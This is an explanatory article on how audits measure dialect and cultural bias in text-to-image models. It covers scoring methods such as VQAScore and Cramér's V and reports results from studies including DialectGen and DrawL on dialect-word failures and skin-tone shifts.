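# Dialect and Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Models: How Audits Measure It and What They Find

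## What do audits of dialect and cultural bias measure?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Researchers audit these models by giving them selected prompts and examining the pictures. Audits of dialect bias test whether a model serves speakers of non-standard dialects as well as other users, and whether the dialect of a prompt changes who appears in the picture. Audits of cultural bias test which cultures a model depicts by default and how it portrays the cultures users ask for.

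*DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tests image models on prompts such as "two ang pows on a table." In Singaporean English, an ang pow is a red packet, an envelope for gifts of money. A Singaporean who types this prompt wants the same picture as an American who types "two red packets on a table." Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, does poorly on the Singaporean version. The failure is obvious from the pictures, but measuring it and finding which part of the system caused it take more work.

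### From prompt to picture

A commercial service runs the image model alongside several other components. A request typically passes through five stages, though the order can vary and companies do not publish every detail.

The first step is prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt, often to add visual detail. If the rewrite turns "ang pows" into "red packets," the image model never receives the dialect word. The rewrite can also add things the user didn't request. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model translate a prompt about two kids opening ang pow, it added Chinese New Year, which pushed the pictures toward lion dances and fireworks.

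A text filter then checks the prompt for forbidden content and may block it. If the prompt passes, the text encoder converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the image generator. Encoders learn from text on the web, so a word that is rare there may get an embedding that is only weakly linked to the right object.

In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), argues that this compression may discard details of under-represented groups, such as cultural artifacts, which no later step can restore. Finally, an image filter checks the finished picture and may withhold it.

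An auditor's access to a model determines what they can observe. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run it on their own machine. Others sell access through an API, an interface for programmers, or offer only a web page.

| Stage | Open weights | API (OpenAI's, late 2026) | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt revision | None, unless the auditor adds it | Rewritten prompt not returned for current models | Usually hidden |
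| Text filter | Auditor can run it separately or leave it out, if the developer published one | A block, sometimes marked "input," with a broad category | A refusal message |
| Text encoder | Embeddings of any prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Image generator | Every picture, with the auditor controlling all settings | Pictures, with some adjustable settings | Pictures |
| Image filter | Same as for the text filter | A block, sometimes marked "output," with a broad category | A refusal message or a missing picture |

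OpenAI's *Images*, the API reference page, lists a field for the revised prompt but notes that the company's GPT Image models do not return it, so an auditor cannot tell from the missing field whether the prompt was rewritten. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the accompanying guide, says that a blocked request may come with a stage and a label such as "harassment" or "violence," but never with the filter's internal scores. An auditor can therefore count how many harmless dialect prompts the filter blocks, but not how many it nearly blocks. A newer edition of the guide also describes a setting for how much the model plans before rendering. Two audits of the same model could disagree only because they used different settings.

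Companies also withdraw models from their APIs. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and GPT Image 1 that October. Zhou and colleagues tested no other OpenAI models, so nobody can now repeat the OpenAI part of their study through the company's API. Anyone who kept a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 can still repeat the study's tests on that model.

### Dialect, language and culture

*DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) uses "dialect" for any variety of a language that people associate with a group of speakers, such as Bostonian English or African American English (AAE), whose speakers share a social and an ethnic identity. Linguists regard both as complete varieties with their own grammatical rules, so a prompt in AAE contains no mistakes for a model to correct. Most audits of English dialects compare them with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American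 institutions favor.

A language is a larger unit than a dialect. Translating a prompt from English into Hindi changes the script and nearly every word, so it is a much cruder intervention than switching dialect. Culture is the food, dress, buildings and customs that a group shares. A prompt can involve dialect or culture without the other, as when a user requests a Singaporean wedding in SAE or a snowman in Singaporean slang. The ang pow example involves both, because the word belongs to a dialect and the object belongs to a culture. Zhou and colleagues removed words for culture-specific things that have no SAE equivalent, so their pairs test whether a model knows the dialect word for an object that SAE can also name.

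Dialects differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, but typed prompts leave out most differences in pronunciation. *DialectGen* swaps single words in its prompts, while *DrawL* changes the grammar. For example, *DrawL* changes "a person with a pig who is real cute" to "a person with a pig who real cute," because African American English allows speakers to drop "is" there.

Changes in grammar and vocabulary have different effects. In a small test with 300 prompts, Zhou and colleagues found that AAE grammar alone lowered three models' match scores by only 0.65 to 1.49 percent, while AAE vocabulary lowered them by 23 to 31 percent. But grammar can also affect who appears in an image, which a match score may not capture. Williams and colleagues found that their grammatical changes, taken together, darkened the skin tones of the people in Stable Diffusion's images.

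### Four measured quantities

*Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (Elsharif, Alzubaidi and Agus, 2025) reviewed 58 studies and found no standardized way of evaluating bias. Much of the work on dialect and culture nevertheless measures one or more of four quantities, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

One thing audits measure is the gap in service quality, meaning how much worse the pictures match the request when the user writes in a dialect. Smith and colleagues call the ideal of having no gap "performance parity".

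Audits also measure how the people depicted change with the dialect of the prompt. This requires prompts that mention a person without describing their appearance, such as "a doctor about to perform a surgery." Williams and colleagues used a classifier to place each figure in the resulting pictures on the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). They then compared the distribution of tones from AAE and SAE prompts. Because the prompts don't specify skin tone, no single picture is right or wrong, and a shift can only be measured across many pictures.

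The cultural default is the culture a system depicts when the prompt names none. An auditor might request "a wedding" a hundred times and count how often the clothes and buildings suggest each country. Deciding what the counts should be is harder. Smith and colleagues distinguish two common targets, equal shares for every group and shares that match real-world statistics. Neither is easy to apply to cultures. Equal shares would give Iceland as many weddings as India, while shares by population would give India and China together about a third of them.

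The last quantity concerns prompts that name a culture. Cultural faithfulness is accuracy of detail, such as whether a bride's clothes belong to the country in the prompt. Stereotyping is harder to identify. Williams and colleagues recount an earlier study in which Stable Diffusion produced a mud-and-straw hut for "an African man and his house" and an upper-middle-class home for "an American man and his house". Some people in Africa do live in such huts, so a reviewer checking one picture at a time might find nothing inaccurate. The stereotype becomes visible only when the hut recurs across many pictures. Flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few features that recur whatever the subject, also requires a set of pictures to detect.

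### Two kinds of harm

These quantities matter for different reasons. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types, two of which are relevant to these audits. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups. Its effects include extra work, such as retyping "ang pows" as "red packets," lost benefits, and a feeling of exclusion. Representational harm occurs when a system's output reinforces unjust hierarchies between social groups, for instance by stereotyping a group or leaving it out. It can affect people who have never used the system.

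A gap in match scores suggests quality-of-service harm, while a narrow cultural default or a stereotyped portrayal suggests representational harm. The shift in who is depicted is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues place it between the two and leave open whether it is harmful. People probably caption their own photographs in their own dialect, so a model trained on those captions would link African American English (AAE) with AAE speakers. Some users might also prefer pictures of people who resemble them.

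However, the same authors point out that if darker-skinned people appear mainly in response to AAE, then images from SAE prompts largely exclude them, and users who want to see them must change how they write. Speakers of other dialects can also imitate AAE, and the shift then associates darker-skinned people with words and content they did not write. The case for harm looks stronger for prompts like the one about the surgeon, because nothing in that request makes the user's dialect relevant to what a surgeon looks like.

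### Scoring a picture against a prompt

Auditors isolate the effect of dialect by using paired prompts that mean the same thing and differ only in the feature under test. If the pictures differ systematically, that feature is the likely cause, as long as the two prompts are synonymous. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if two speakers of the dialect confirmed that both prompts meant the same thing.

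Auditors also have to control for chance. A generator that starts from random noise produces a different picture each time, and a number called the random seed determines that noise. Auditors therefore generate several pictures per prompt, using different seeds, and average the results. Williams and colleagues made four per prompt. Smith and colleagues complain that most studies of performance parity treat a gap of zero as the goal without accounting for this uncertainty in their calculations, which makes it hard to tell bias from chance.

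Next, something has to judge whether each picture shows two red packets. Human raters can do it, but a large audit produces thousands of pictures, so most auditors rely on automatic scores. CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed for rating image captions, uses a model called CLIP that learned from 400 million images and captions. CLIP converts the picture and the text into one embedding each. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a standard measure of similarity:

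CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. However, CLIP is largely insensitive to word order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) notes that it tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse."

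Their alternative, VQAScore, uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The question is always "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no," with the prompt in the gap. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes." *DEPICT* (2026) still uses this question, combined with more specific ones.

Suppose an auditor generates two pictures from "two red packets on a table," and they get VQAScores of 0.90 and 0.80, an average of 0.85. Two pictures from "two ang pows on a table" get 0.60 and 0.42, an average of 0.51. The dialect drop is the loss as a share of the SAE score: (0.85 − 0.51) / 0.85, or 40 percent. Zhou and colleagues use a model to score all four pictures against the SAE wording. Scoring the last two against "ang pows" could distort the result if the scoring model misinterpreted the word.

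A single number doesn't show why an image scored low. *TIFA* (2023) provides more detail by turning each prompt into several multiple-choice questions and reporting the share that a question-answering model gets right from the picture. More recent work uses a vision-language model as a judge that gives fuller assessments. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which studies figures of speech in prompts, the judge answers four set questions about each picture and gives a short reason. A cultural audit can use the same format to ask separately about clothing, food and architecture, but the answers depend on what the judge has learned about the culture.

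### Percentages and percentage points

In the invented example, the fall from 85 to 51 on a 100-point scale is a drop of 34 points, or 40 percent. Researchers publish results in both units, sometimes without specifying which. Zhou and colleagues report that the average VQAScore of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 fell from 92.22 to 67.77 for short prompts in Indian English, a drop of 24.45 points, or 26.51 percent.

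Whether a gain is relative or in points can change how a comparison looks. The same paper reports a gain of 34.4 percent on dialect prompts from its own remedy for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at most 6.8 percent from rewriting the prompts. The first figure is a relative gain, from 57.8 to 77.68, but the second is in points, from 57.8 to 64.6, which is a relative gain of 11.8 percent. The paper's remedy is still clearly better, but its gain is about three times as large, not five times as the printed figures suggest.

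Even in the same unit, drops on different metrics are not comparable. On those Indian English prompts, GPT Image 1's CLIPScore fell from 31.21 to 27.51, or 11.9 percent, less than half the relative drop in VQAScore. (The values appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, without the factor of 2.5. That choice affects a loss in points but cancels out of a percentage.)

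## Do image generators understand dialect words?

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) includes a small, early test of whether image generators understand dialect words. Its benchmark, HEIM, compares 26 models on twelve qualities, including photorealism and speed. For the dialect test, the researchers took captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and replaced words with African American English (AAE) equivalents where these existed. Crowdworkers then rated how well the generated images matched the descriptions, from 1 to 5.

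The effects were small. About half of the models received somewhat lower ratings on the altered captions. The paper's example of a larger drop is 0.25 points for Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion with extra training on pictures from another generator, Midjourney. Typos in the same captions lowered ratings by up to 0.2 points, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that dialect affected image models about as much as typos did.

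The captions probably explain much of this. One of them is "A birthday cake explicit in nature makes a gurl laugh," where the only dialect feature is the spelling of "girl." A model that can't interpret "gurl" can still draw a birthday cake and somebody laughing at it, so the image will lose little. A caption with no replaceable word would have stayed unchanged, which pulls the average effect toward zero. The test also covered only one dialect, and Lee and colleagues don't mention having its speakers check the altered captions.

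### Building better pairs

In *DialectGen*, published in October 2025, the dialect word is always central to the picture. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,126 words from dictionaries of regional English, covering five dialects: AAE, British English, Indian English, Singaporean English and Chicano English, a variety with strong Spanish influence. They removed potentially derogatory words and words with no equivalent in Standard American English (SAE), then matched each remaining word with an SAE one, such as "kicks" with "sneakers," "loo" with "bathroom" and "sotong" with "squid."

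GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote prompts describing scenes that used the SAE words. Each word had to be the main object, the main action or a prominent feature of the main object. Replacing the SAE word with the dialect word produced the second prompt in each pair. Concise prompts have at most about six words ("a squid on a counter"), while detailed prompts have at least about nine ("a large squid in an aquarium with colorful coral"). The researchers expect casual users' prompts to be more like the concise ones and professionals' prompts to be more like the detailed ones.

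This produced 6,552 prompts, which went to dialect speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers first stated which dialect they spoke, then took a quiz on which sentences sounded acceptable to them. They could take part only if their quiz answers matched that dialect.

Two speakers independently judged each pair. Both had to agree that the dialect prompt made sense, meant exactly the same as the SAE prompt, and had no other reasonable reading in SAE. "A man driving his whip" passes because "driving" rules out a leather whip and leaves the AAE meaning, a car. "A woman playing football" fails as a British prompt for soccer because an American could picture American football.

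The speakers rejected 35.9 percent of the prompts, which left 4,200, or 2,100 pairs. An audit that has a language model write its dialect prompts and doesn't have speakers check them therefore risks using many that speakers would reject. The check was also quick, with seventeen people doing all of it at an estimated 12 seconds per judgment.

Some of the surviving pairs are almost as easy as "gurl." Zhou and colleagues' released dataset pairs "a lil baby" with "a little baby," and does the same for a dog, a cat and a horse. It also contains harder prompts such as "a parked whip," which gives a model almost no context. The AAE results average over both easy and hard pairs.

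### Calculating the drop

The dialect drop is (S − D) / S, where S and D are the average VQAScores of the pictures from the SAE and the dialect prompts. VQAScore rates both sets against the SAE wording, so a leather whip drawn for "a parked whip" counts as a failure even if the scoring model would misinterpret the word too. The measure is valid only if the speakers were right that the two prompts mean the same thing.

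Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 78.80 out of 100 on the SAE prompts in the concise Singaporean pairs and 56.36 on the dialect prompts. The drop is 22.44 points, or 28.48 percent of the SAE score.

The paper describes calculating the percentage drop for each pair and then averaging the drops, but its published percentages match the drop between the average scores, as in the Singaporean example. The two methods can give different results. If one pair falls from 90 to 45 and another from 50 to 45, the individual drops are 50 and 10 percent, which average 30 percent. The average score, however, falls from 70 to 45, a drop of 35.7 percent. Comparing a new model with the published figures therefore requires calculating its drop from the average scores.

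### Results by dialect

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve image models and five video models. The table shows the VQAScore drops, in percent, for six of the image models. The dialect columns cover concise prompts, and the overall figures are plain averages across the five dialects. FLUX.1 [dev] is a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs.

| Model | AAE | British | Chicano | Indian | Singaporean | Overall, concise | Overall, detailed |
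|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 19.5 | 8.7 | 36.5 | 42.2 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | 35.9 | 8.0 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 20.2 |
| DALL-E 3, without prompt revision (2023) | 19.0 | 3.6 | 42.0 | 31.9 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 30.6 | 10.8 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 32.6 | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 28.3 | 9.7 | 42.7 | 41.9 | 24.6 | 29.4 | 19.5 |
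| GPT Image 1 (2025) | 26.1 | 5.2 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 11.0 |

No image model's performance dropped more than 10.83 percent on British English, which fits the fact that British words are much more common in training data. Nearly every model has its largest drops on Chicano and Indian English, often more than 40 percent. Drops on AAE and Singaporean English usually fall in between.

In HEIM, Lee and colleagues found the smallest dialect gap in DALL-E Mini, a small open model from 2022. *DialectGen* contradicts this result. On its concise AAE prompts, DALL-E Mini's performance drops by 33.91 percent, more than that of any other image model except DALL-E 2. A model can look robust to dialect when the dialect words in the prompts hardly affect what the picture should show.

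A drop of 42 percent is the average loss when a short prompt depends on one of the selected words. The study does not measure how often that happens in real use, so the columns do not rank how badly the models serve each group of speakers. The words come from dictionaries, and the drops do not weight them by how often people use them. The Indian list includes "matha" (monastery) and "dai" (midwife), and the Chicano list includes "carnal" (brother). An Indian user who types "monastery" instead of "matha" avoids the drop. The differences between dialects also depend on the lists. AAE might look worse without "lil," and Indian English might look better with more words that have spread abroad.

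Sometimes the model seems not to recognize a dialect word. Given "brinjal," for example, FLUX.1 doesn't draw the eggplants an Indian user would expect. In other cases, the word has another meaning in SAE, and the model draws that one. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to do this even when the rest of the prompt makes the SAE meaning absurd. For "A man driving his whip," DALL-E Mini leaves out the car. Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes one, but the driver's torso often sticks out through it.

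Image generators fail on dialect words mainly because of how they process the word, and rarely because they can't draw the object. They score far higher when the prompt asks for the same thing in Standard American English (SAE), and retraining only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 closes most of the gap.

### Short and long prompts

Every model had a smaller drop on detailed prompts than on concise ones. FLUX.1's drop was 32.26 percent on concise prompts and 21.25 percent on detailed ones, and GPT Image 1's was 19.18 and 10.97 percent. Zhou and colleagues think that longer prompts help models infer what an unfamiliar word means. For example, the sotong in "a sotong on a counter" could be almost anything, but it is clearly a sea creature when the prompt is "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral."

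That is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute. A picture of a large fish in a coral aquarium matches most of the detailed prompt, and a lenient scorer might reward it for the water and the coral. The model's score would then rise even if it understood "sotong" no better. Asking separately whether the picture shows a squid would distinguish these explanations. VQAScore and the study's human ratings can't distinguish them because both judge the prompt as a whole.

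Prompt length also matters when quoting the study. Its abstract reports that current models' performance drops by 32.26 to 48.17 percent when a prompt contains a single dialect word. This range combines two different tests. The lower figure is FLUX.1's VQAScore drop on concise prompts, and the upper figure comes from human ratings of Wan 2.1, a video model from Alibaba.

On concise prompts, ten of the twelve image models had a smaller VQAScore drop than the low end of the abstract's range. The drops ranged from 18.25 percent, for DALL-E 3 with prompt revision, to 32.79 percent, for DALL-E 2. On detailed prompts, they ranged from 10.77 to 21.44 percent.

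### Why newer models can have larger drops

The overall dialect drop on concise prompts grew from 26.70 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022, to 29.43 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in October 2024.

| Prompt pairs | SD 1.4, SAE | SD 1.4, dialect | SD 1.4, drop | SD 3.5 Large, SAE | SD 3.5 Large, dialect | SD 3.5 Large, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 76.47 | 60.66 | 20.67% | 83.91 | 60.16 | 28.30% |
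| British | 79.08 | 71.46 | 9.64% | 89.22 | 80.53 | 9.74% |
| Chicano | 78.86 | 51.31 | 34.94% | 85.33 | 48.93 | 42.66% |
| Indian | 80.88 | 47.50 | 41.27% | 88.69 | 51.53 | 41.90% |
| Singaporean | 78.92 | 57.64 | 26.96% | 83.79 | 63.21 | 24.56% |

The newer model's AAE score barely changed, from 60.66 to 60.16, while its score for the matching SAE prompts rose by more than seven points. The drop from SAE to AAE therefore grew from 20.67 to 28.30 percent. The newer model is better at drawing a car when the prompt says "car," but not when it uses "whip," an AAE word for a car.

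People who typed AAE words in 2024 got about the same match as in 2022, so their results got worse only relative to those of SAE users. An audit of equal service is supposed to measure that gap. The percentage drop grew because almost all of the improvement went to SAE prompts. It would have shrunk if both scores had risen by the same number of points, so the formula doesn't explain the increase.

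British English gained almost as much as SAE. Singaporean English gained slightly more than its SAE prompts, so its drop shrank. Only the Chicano English score declined by more than a point. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of half a point, including the decline for AAE, are best treated as no change.

The drop also needs to be read alongside the scores, as OpenAI's models show. GPT Image 1 has a larger AAE drop than DALL-E 3 without prompt revision, 26.12 percent against 18.97 percent, mostly because it scores higher on the SAE prompts, at 88.62 against 82.80. Their scores on the AAE prompts are close, at 65.47 and 67.09.

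GPT Image 1 scored higher than DALL-E 3 on three other dialects, with 65.31 versus 50.43 on Chicano English, 67.77 versus 58.80 on Indian English and 77.67 versus 64.30 on Singaporean English. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the image generator itself. Prompt revision alone cut DALL-E 3's overall drop from 24.39 to 18.25 percent, slightly below GPT Image 1's 19.18 percent, and OpenAI's API does not show whether GPT Image 1 does something similar internally.

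### How far to trust the scores

All of these comparisons depend on VQAScore. Zhou and colleagues checked it against human ratings of 5 percent of the outputs. Three raters scored each picture or video from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the SAE prompt, and the researchers calculated drops from those ratings with the same formula. The human drops had a correlation of 0.968 with the VQAScore drops, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.924 with the CLIPScore drops.

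The correlation of 0.968 between VQAScore and human judgments is for the models' overall drops, not for individual pictures. Each drop is an average over many outputs, so a score that is too high for one picture can cancel out a score that is too low for another. VQAScore could therefore misjudge many pictures and still put the models in nearly the same order as people do. Including models with extreme drops, such as Wan 2.1, also tends to raise a correlation.

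The result therefore supports using VQAScore to compare models. It is much weaker evidence that the score can identify which pictures failed, or that it works equally well for each dialect. Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.42 between CLIPScore and human ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts, but the two results don't conflict because Lee and colleagues compared scores rather than dialect drops.

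VQAScore can also correlate highly with human ratings and still consistently differ from them in the size of the drop. On concise prompts, human ratings fell more than VQAScore for every image model. They fell by 36.43 percent for FLUX.1, compared with 32.26 percent for VQAScore, and by 22.18 percent for GPT Image 1, compared with 19.18 percent. If the raters are right, VQAScore slightly understates the drop on these prompts. On detailed prompts the differences go both ways; for GPT Image 1, for example, human ratings fell by 8.98 percent and VQAScore by 10.97 percent.

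The raters didn't need to speak the dialects, because they judged the pictures against the SAE wording. This is sensible for most words. Anyone can tell whether a picture shows an eggplant, and a rater who never sees the word "brinjal" can't be confused by it.

It works less well when the SAE equivalent is also unfamiliar. Someone who has never received an ang pow might accept any two red parcels as "two red packets on a table", while a Singaporean would expect envelopes for money. Dialect speakers approved the prompts, but the design did not require any of them to look at the pictures.

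### Vocabulary and grammar

The main *DialectGen* pairs don't vary grammar, so the researchers tested it separately by running 300 SAE prompts through Multi-VALUE, a system that rewrites SAE sentences with the grammar of other dialects. In one of their AAE examples, "There is no food on the table" becomes "There ain't no food on the table." The table shows the drop in VQAScore that each kind of change caused in three models.

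| Change to the prompt | DALL-E Mini | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE grammar | 1.20% | 0.65% | 1.49% |
| AAE vocabulary | 31.35% | 25.39% | 23.26% |
| Both | 32.22% | 26.43% | 25.10% |

Dialect grammar hardly changes these match scores. Adding it to prompts that already contain dialect words lowers the scores about as much as using it alone, so the two don't seem to make each other's effects worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that grammar has little effect because text encoders built like CLIP treat a prompt much like a bag of words, with little regard for how the words fit together. A simpler reason may also be that a short description of a scene gives grammar few chances to change what the picture should show. "There ain't no food on the table," for example, still names the food and the table. The experiment was small, covered one dialect and, as far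 as the paper describes, did not have speakers check the rewritten sentences.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), a later study of safety filters, supports the same conclusion, although at first it seems to contradict the main results. The researchers used the language model GPT-5.4 to expand 2,400 harmless MS-COCO captions into longer prompts and translate them into five dialects. They then generated images from the SAE and dialect versions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same random seeds, and compared the images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

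The average similarity ranged from 0.86 for Jamaican English to 0.91 for Indian English, so Indian English changed the pictures least in this study. Pictures from different SAE prompts about the same kind of subject, such as food, averaged only 0.65. In *DialectGen*, however, the same model has its largest drop on Indian English, at 41.27 percent.

The wording of the prompts could explain the difference. One prompt translated into Chicano English begins "lil girl sittin at the dinner table, lookin at a white ceramic plate." It still uses the standard words for the girl, the table and the plate. A model could ignore the altered spellings and still draw the right scene, but it could not draw "a sotong on a counter" correctly without knowing what "sotong" means.

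The measurements differ too. CLIP similarity measures how much two pictures resemble each other overall, and a market stall full of the wrong vegetable would still look a lot like one full of eggplants.

The studies suggest that an image model can handle a dialect prompt as long as it recognizes the words for the main things in the picture. They don't show how often real prompts meet that condition. Kim and colleagues relied on machine translation without native speakers, which may miss words that people use. Zhou and colleagues put a dialect word in every prompt, which must overstate how often such words occur. Prompts that dialect speakers had typed for their own purposes would give a better estimate than either study.

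### Several dialect words at once

Speakers who use one dialect word may well use another in the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues also wrote 100 new pairs in Indian English, each with two or three replaceable words. They measured the effect of replacing one word, then two or three.

| Model | SAE score | One dialect word | Two or three dialect words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mini | 72.39 | 48.65 (−32.8%) | 32.47 (−55.1%) |
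| FLUX.1 [dev] | 83.04 | 54.81 (−34.0%) | 38.90 (−53.2%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 88.73 | 56.21 (−36.7%) | 37.62 (−57.6%) |

The paper reports a drop of 46.26 percent for FLUX.1 with several words, but the scores it lists, 83.04 and 38.90, give a drop of 53.2 percent. With that correction, all three models' scores fall by more than half.

The researchers describe the problem as compositional, meaning that misunderstandings become more severe as dialect words accumulate. If each dialect word removes about a third of the remaining score, two words leave about 44 percent of the original, a drop of 56 percent. The models' scores fall by close to that amount, so there is no sign here that dialect words do extra damage in combination. Even so, the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the best of the three models on SAE prompts, falls below 38 with two dialect words.

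### Newer models and other languages

The newest image model tested in *DialectGen* is GPT Image 1, from April 2025. There appears to be no published test of dialect words on the leading image models of 2026. General benchmarks don't fill the gap. For example, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0, on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in English and Chinese. This tests how models handle different languages and prompt lengths but doesn't isolate the effect of a dialect word.

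Li and colleagues also argue that the leading models have largely mastered basic prompt following. They may follow dialect prompts well too, but general progress doesn't guarantee it. Over two years, Stable Diffusion got much better at prompts in Standard American English without getting better at those in African American English.

Newer image generators may well understand dialect better. GPT Image 1 did far better than most older models on Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Zhou and colleagues also note that a language model such as GPT-5 can often translate a dialect sentence into SAE correctly. A newer image system might make better use of that knowledge. The prompt pairs are public, so testing GPT Image 2 on them would be fairly easy.

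There appears to be no published test of whether image generators understand dialect words in languages other than English, though work on Arabic comes close. *JEEM* (2025) covers four Arabic dialects, but it tests how well models understand and describe pictures, not how well they generate them. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) evaluates an Arabic image generator with 1,000 prompts and twelve criteria, including the correctness of clothing and the quality of Arabic text in the picture, but none of the criteria covers dialect.

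Kim and colleagues translated prompts into Egyptian Arabic and Bavarian, but used them only to test a text filter. Some of the dialect words left untested on image generators are everyday ones. The instructions to the translating model include the Cairo words "tarabeza" (table) and "gazma" (shoe), which both differ from the standard Arabic.

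## Does the dialect or language of a prompt change who and what is depicted?

Zhou and colleagues found that African American English (AAE) grammar hardly lowers match scores, but these scores don't measure who appears in the picture. *DrawL*, by Williams and colleagues, appears to be the first study to test whether dialect changes who is depicted. It compared the skin tones of the people Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew for prompts in AAE and in Standard American English (SAE).

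### How *DrawL* built its prompts

The researchers used an atlas of English varieties to choose nine grammatical features that are pervasive in AAE. They started with prompts that an industry partner's employees had typed while testing an internal image generator. They rewrote each prompt to include a person, so a dog doing chemistry became a person doing chemistry. The lead author, a native speaker of both AAE and the standard variety, then edited the prompts by hand. Each edit was meant to add a single AAE feature by changing or deleting no more than two words.

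This produced 607 pairs, each in three versions, about "a man," "a woman" and "a person," for a total of 1,821 prompts in each dialect. The study had four pictures per prompt, or 14,568 across both dialects. A classifier then placed each figure on the Monk Skin Tone Scale.

Having a native speaker write the pairs avoids the main weakness of machine translation, which can produce sentences that no speaker would use. But it also ties the results to one person's AAE, and the lead author notes that speakers in other regions may talk differently. Not all the pairs differ only in dialect. In the paper's example for "don't," the SAE prompt calls the chemist "they" and the AAE prompt calls the chemist "she," so any difference between the two sets of pictures could come from the pronoun.

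### Cramér's V

To measure how strongly skin tone depends on dialect, Williams and colleagues used Cramér's V, a statistic for the association between two sets of categories. It starts from a table of counts, here with two rows for the dialects and ten columns for the skin tones. The chi-squared statistic measures how far those counts are from what they would be if dialect made no difference. For each cell, it takes the squared difference between the actual and the expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Cramér's V then rescales the total:

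V = sqrt(chi-squared / (n × min(rows − 1, columns − 1)))

Here n is the number of people in the table. V is 0 when the two dialects produce identical skin tone distributions and 1 when the dialect can always be identified from skin tone.

Suppose an auditor labels each figure either "light" or "dark," and 36 of 100 figures from SAE prompts are dark, compared with 64 of 100 from AAE prompts. If dialect had no effect, the auditor would expect 50 figures in each of the four cells, so each count is off by 14. Chi-squared is 4 × 14² / 50, or 15.68, and V is the square root of 15.68 / 200, or 0.28.

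That is close to the study's overall V of 0.272, which Williams and colleagues classify as a moderate association. They use "weak" for values from 0.1 to 0.2, "moderate" up to 0.4, "relatively strong" up to 0.6 and "strong" up to 0.8. The table shows V for each feature and the direction of the shift across all prompts.

| Feature | SAE wording → AAE wording | All prompts | "A man" | "A woman" | "A person" | Direction |
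|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finna" | "is about to break" → "finna break" | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.594 | Darker |
| Completive "done" | "climbed" → "done climbed" | 0.437 | 0.502 | 0.428 | 0.446 | Darker |
| Habitual "be" | "camps" → "be camping" | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.463 | 0.472 | Darker |
| Dropped "is" | "is real cute" → "real cute" | 0.247 | 0.205 | 0.288 | 0.283 | Darker |
| "Ain't" | "is not" → "ain't" | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.276 | Lighter |
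| Quotative "all" | "says" → "is all" | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.259 | Little effect |
| Double negative | "won't ever" → "won't never" | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.246 | 0.220 | Darker |
| Double modal | "should" → "should ought to" | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.243 | 0.194 | Lighter |
| "Don't" for "doesn't" | "doesn't look" → "don't look" | 0.105 | 0.149 | 0.214 | 0.124 | Contradictory |
| All nine features | | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.251 | Darker |

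For "don't," the paper first describes a weak shift toward darker skin and later a shift toward lighter skin.

Part of what *DrawL* reports as an effect of grammar may come from the model recognizing particular words, so the differences between the changes matter more than their average effect. "Finna" has by far the largest effect on the list, and it is also the least purely grammatical change because it adds a distinctive word. Dropping "is" adds no word, and its effect is about a third as large.

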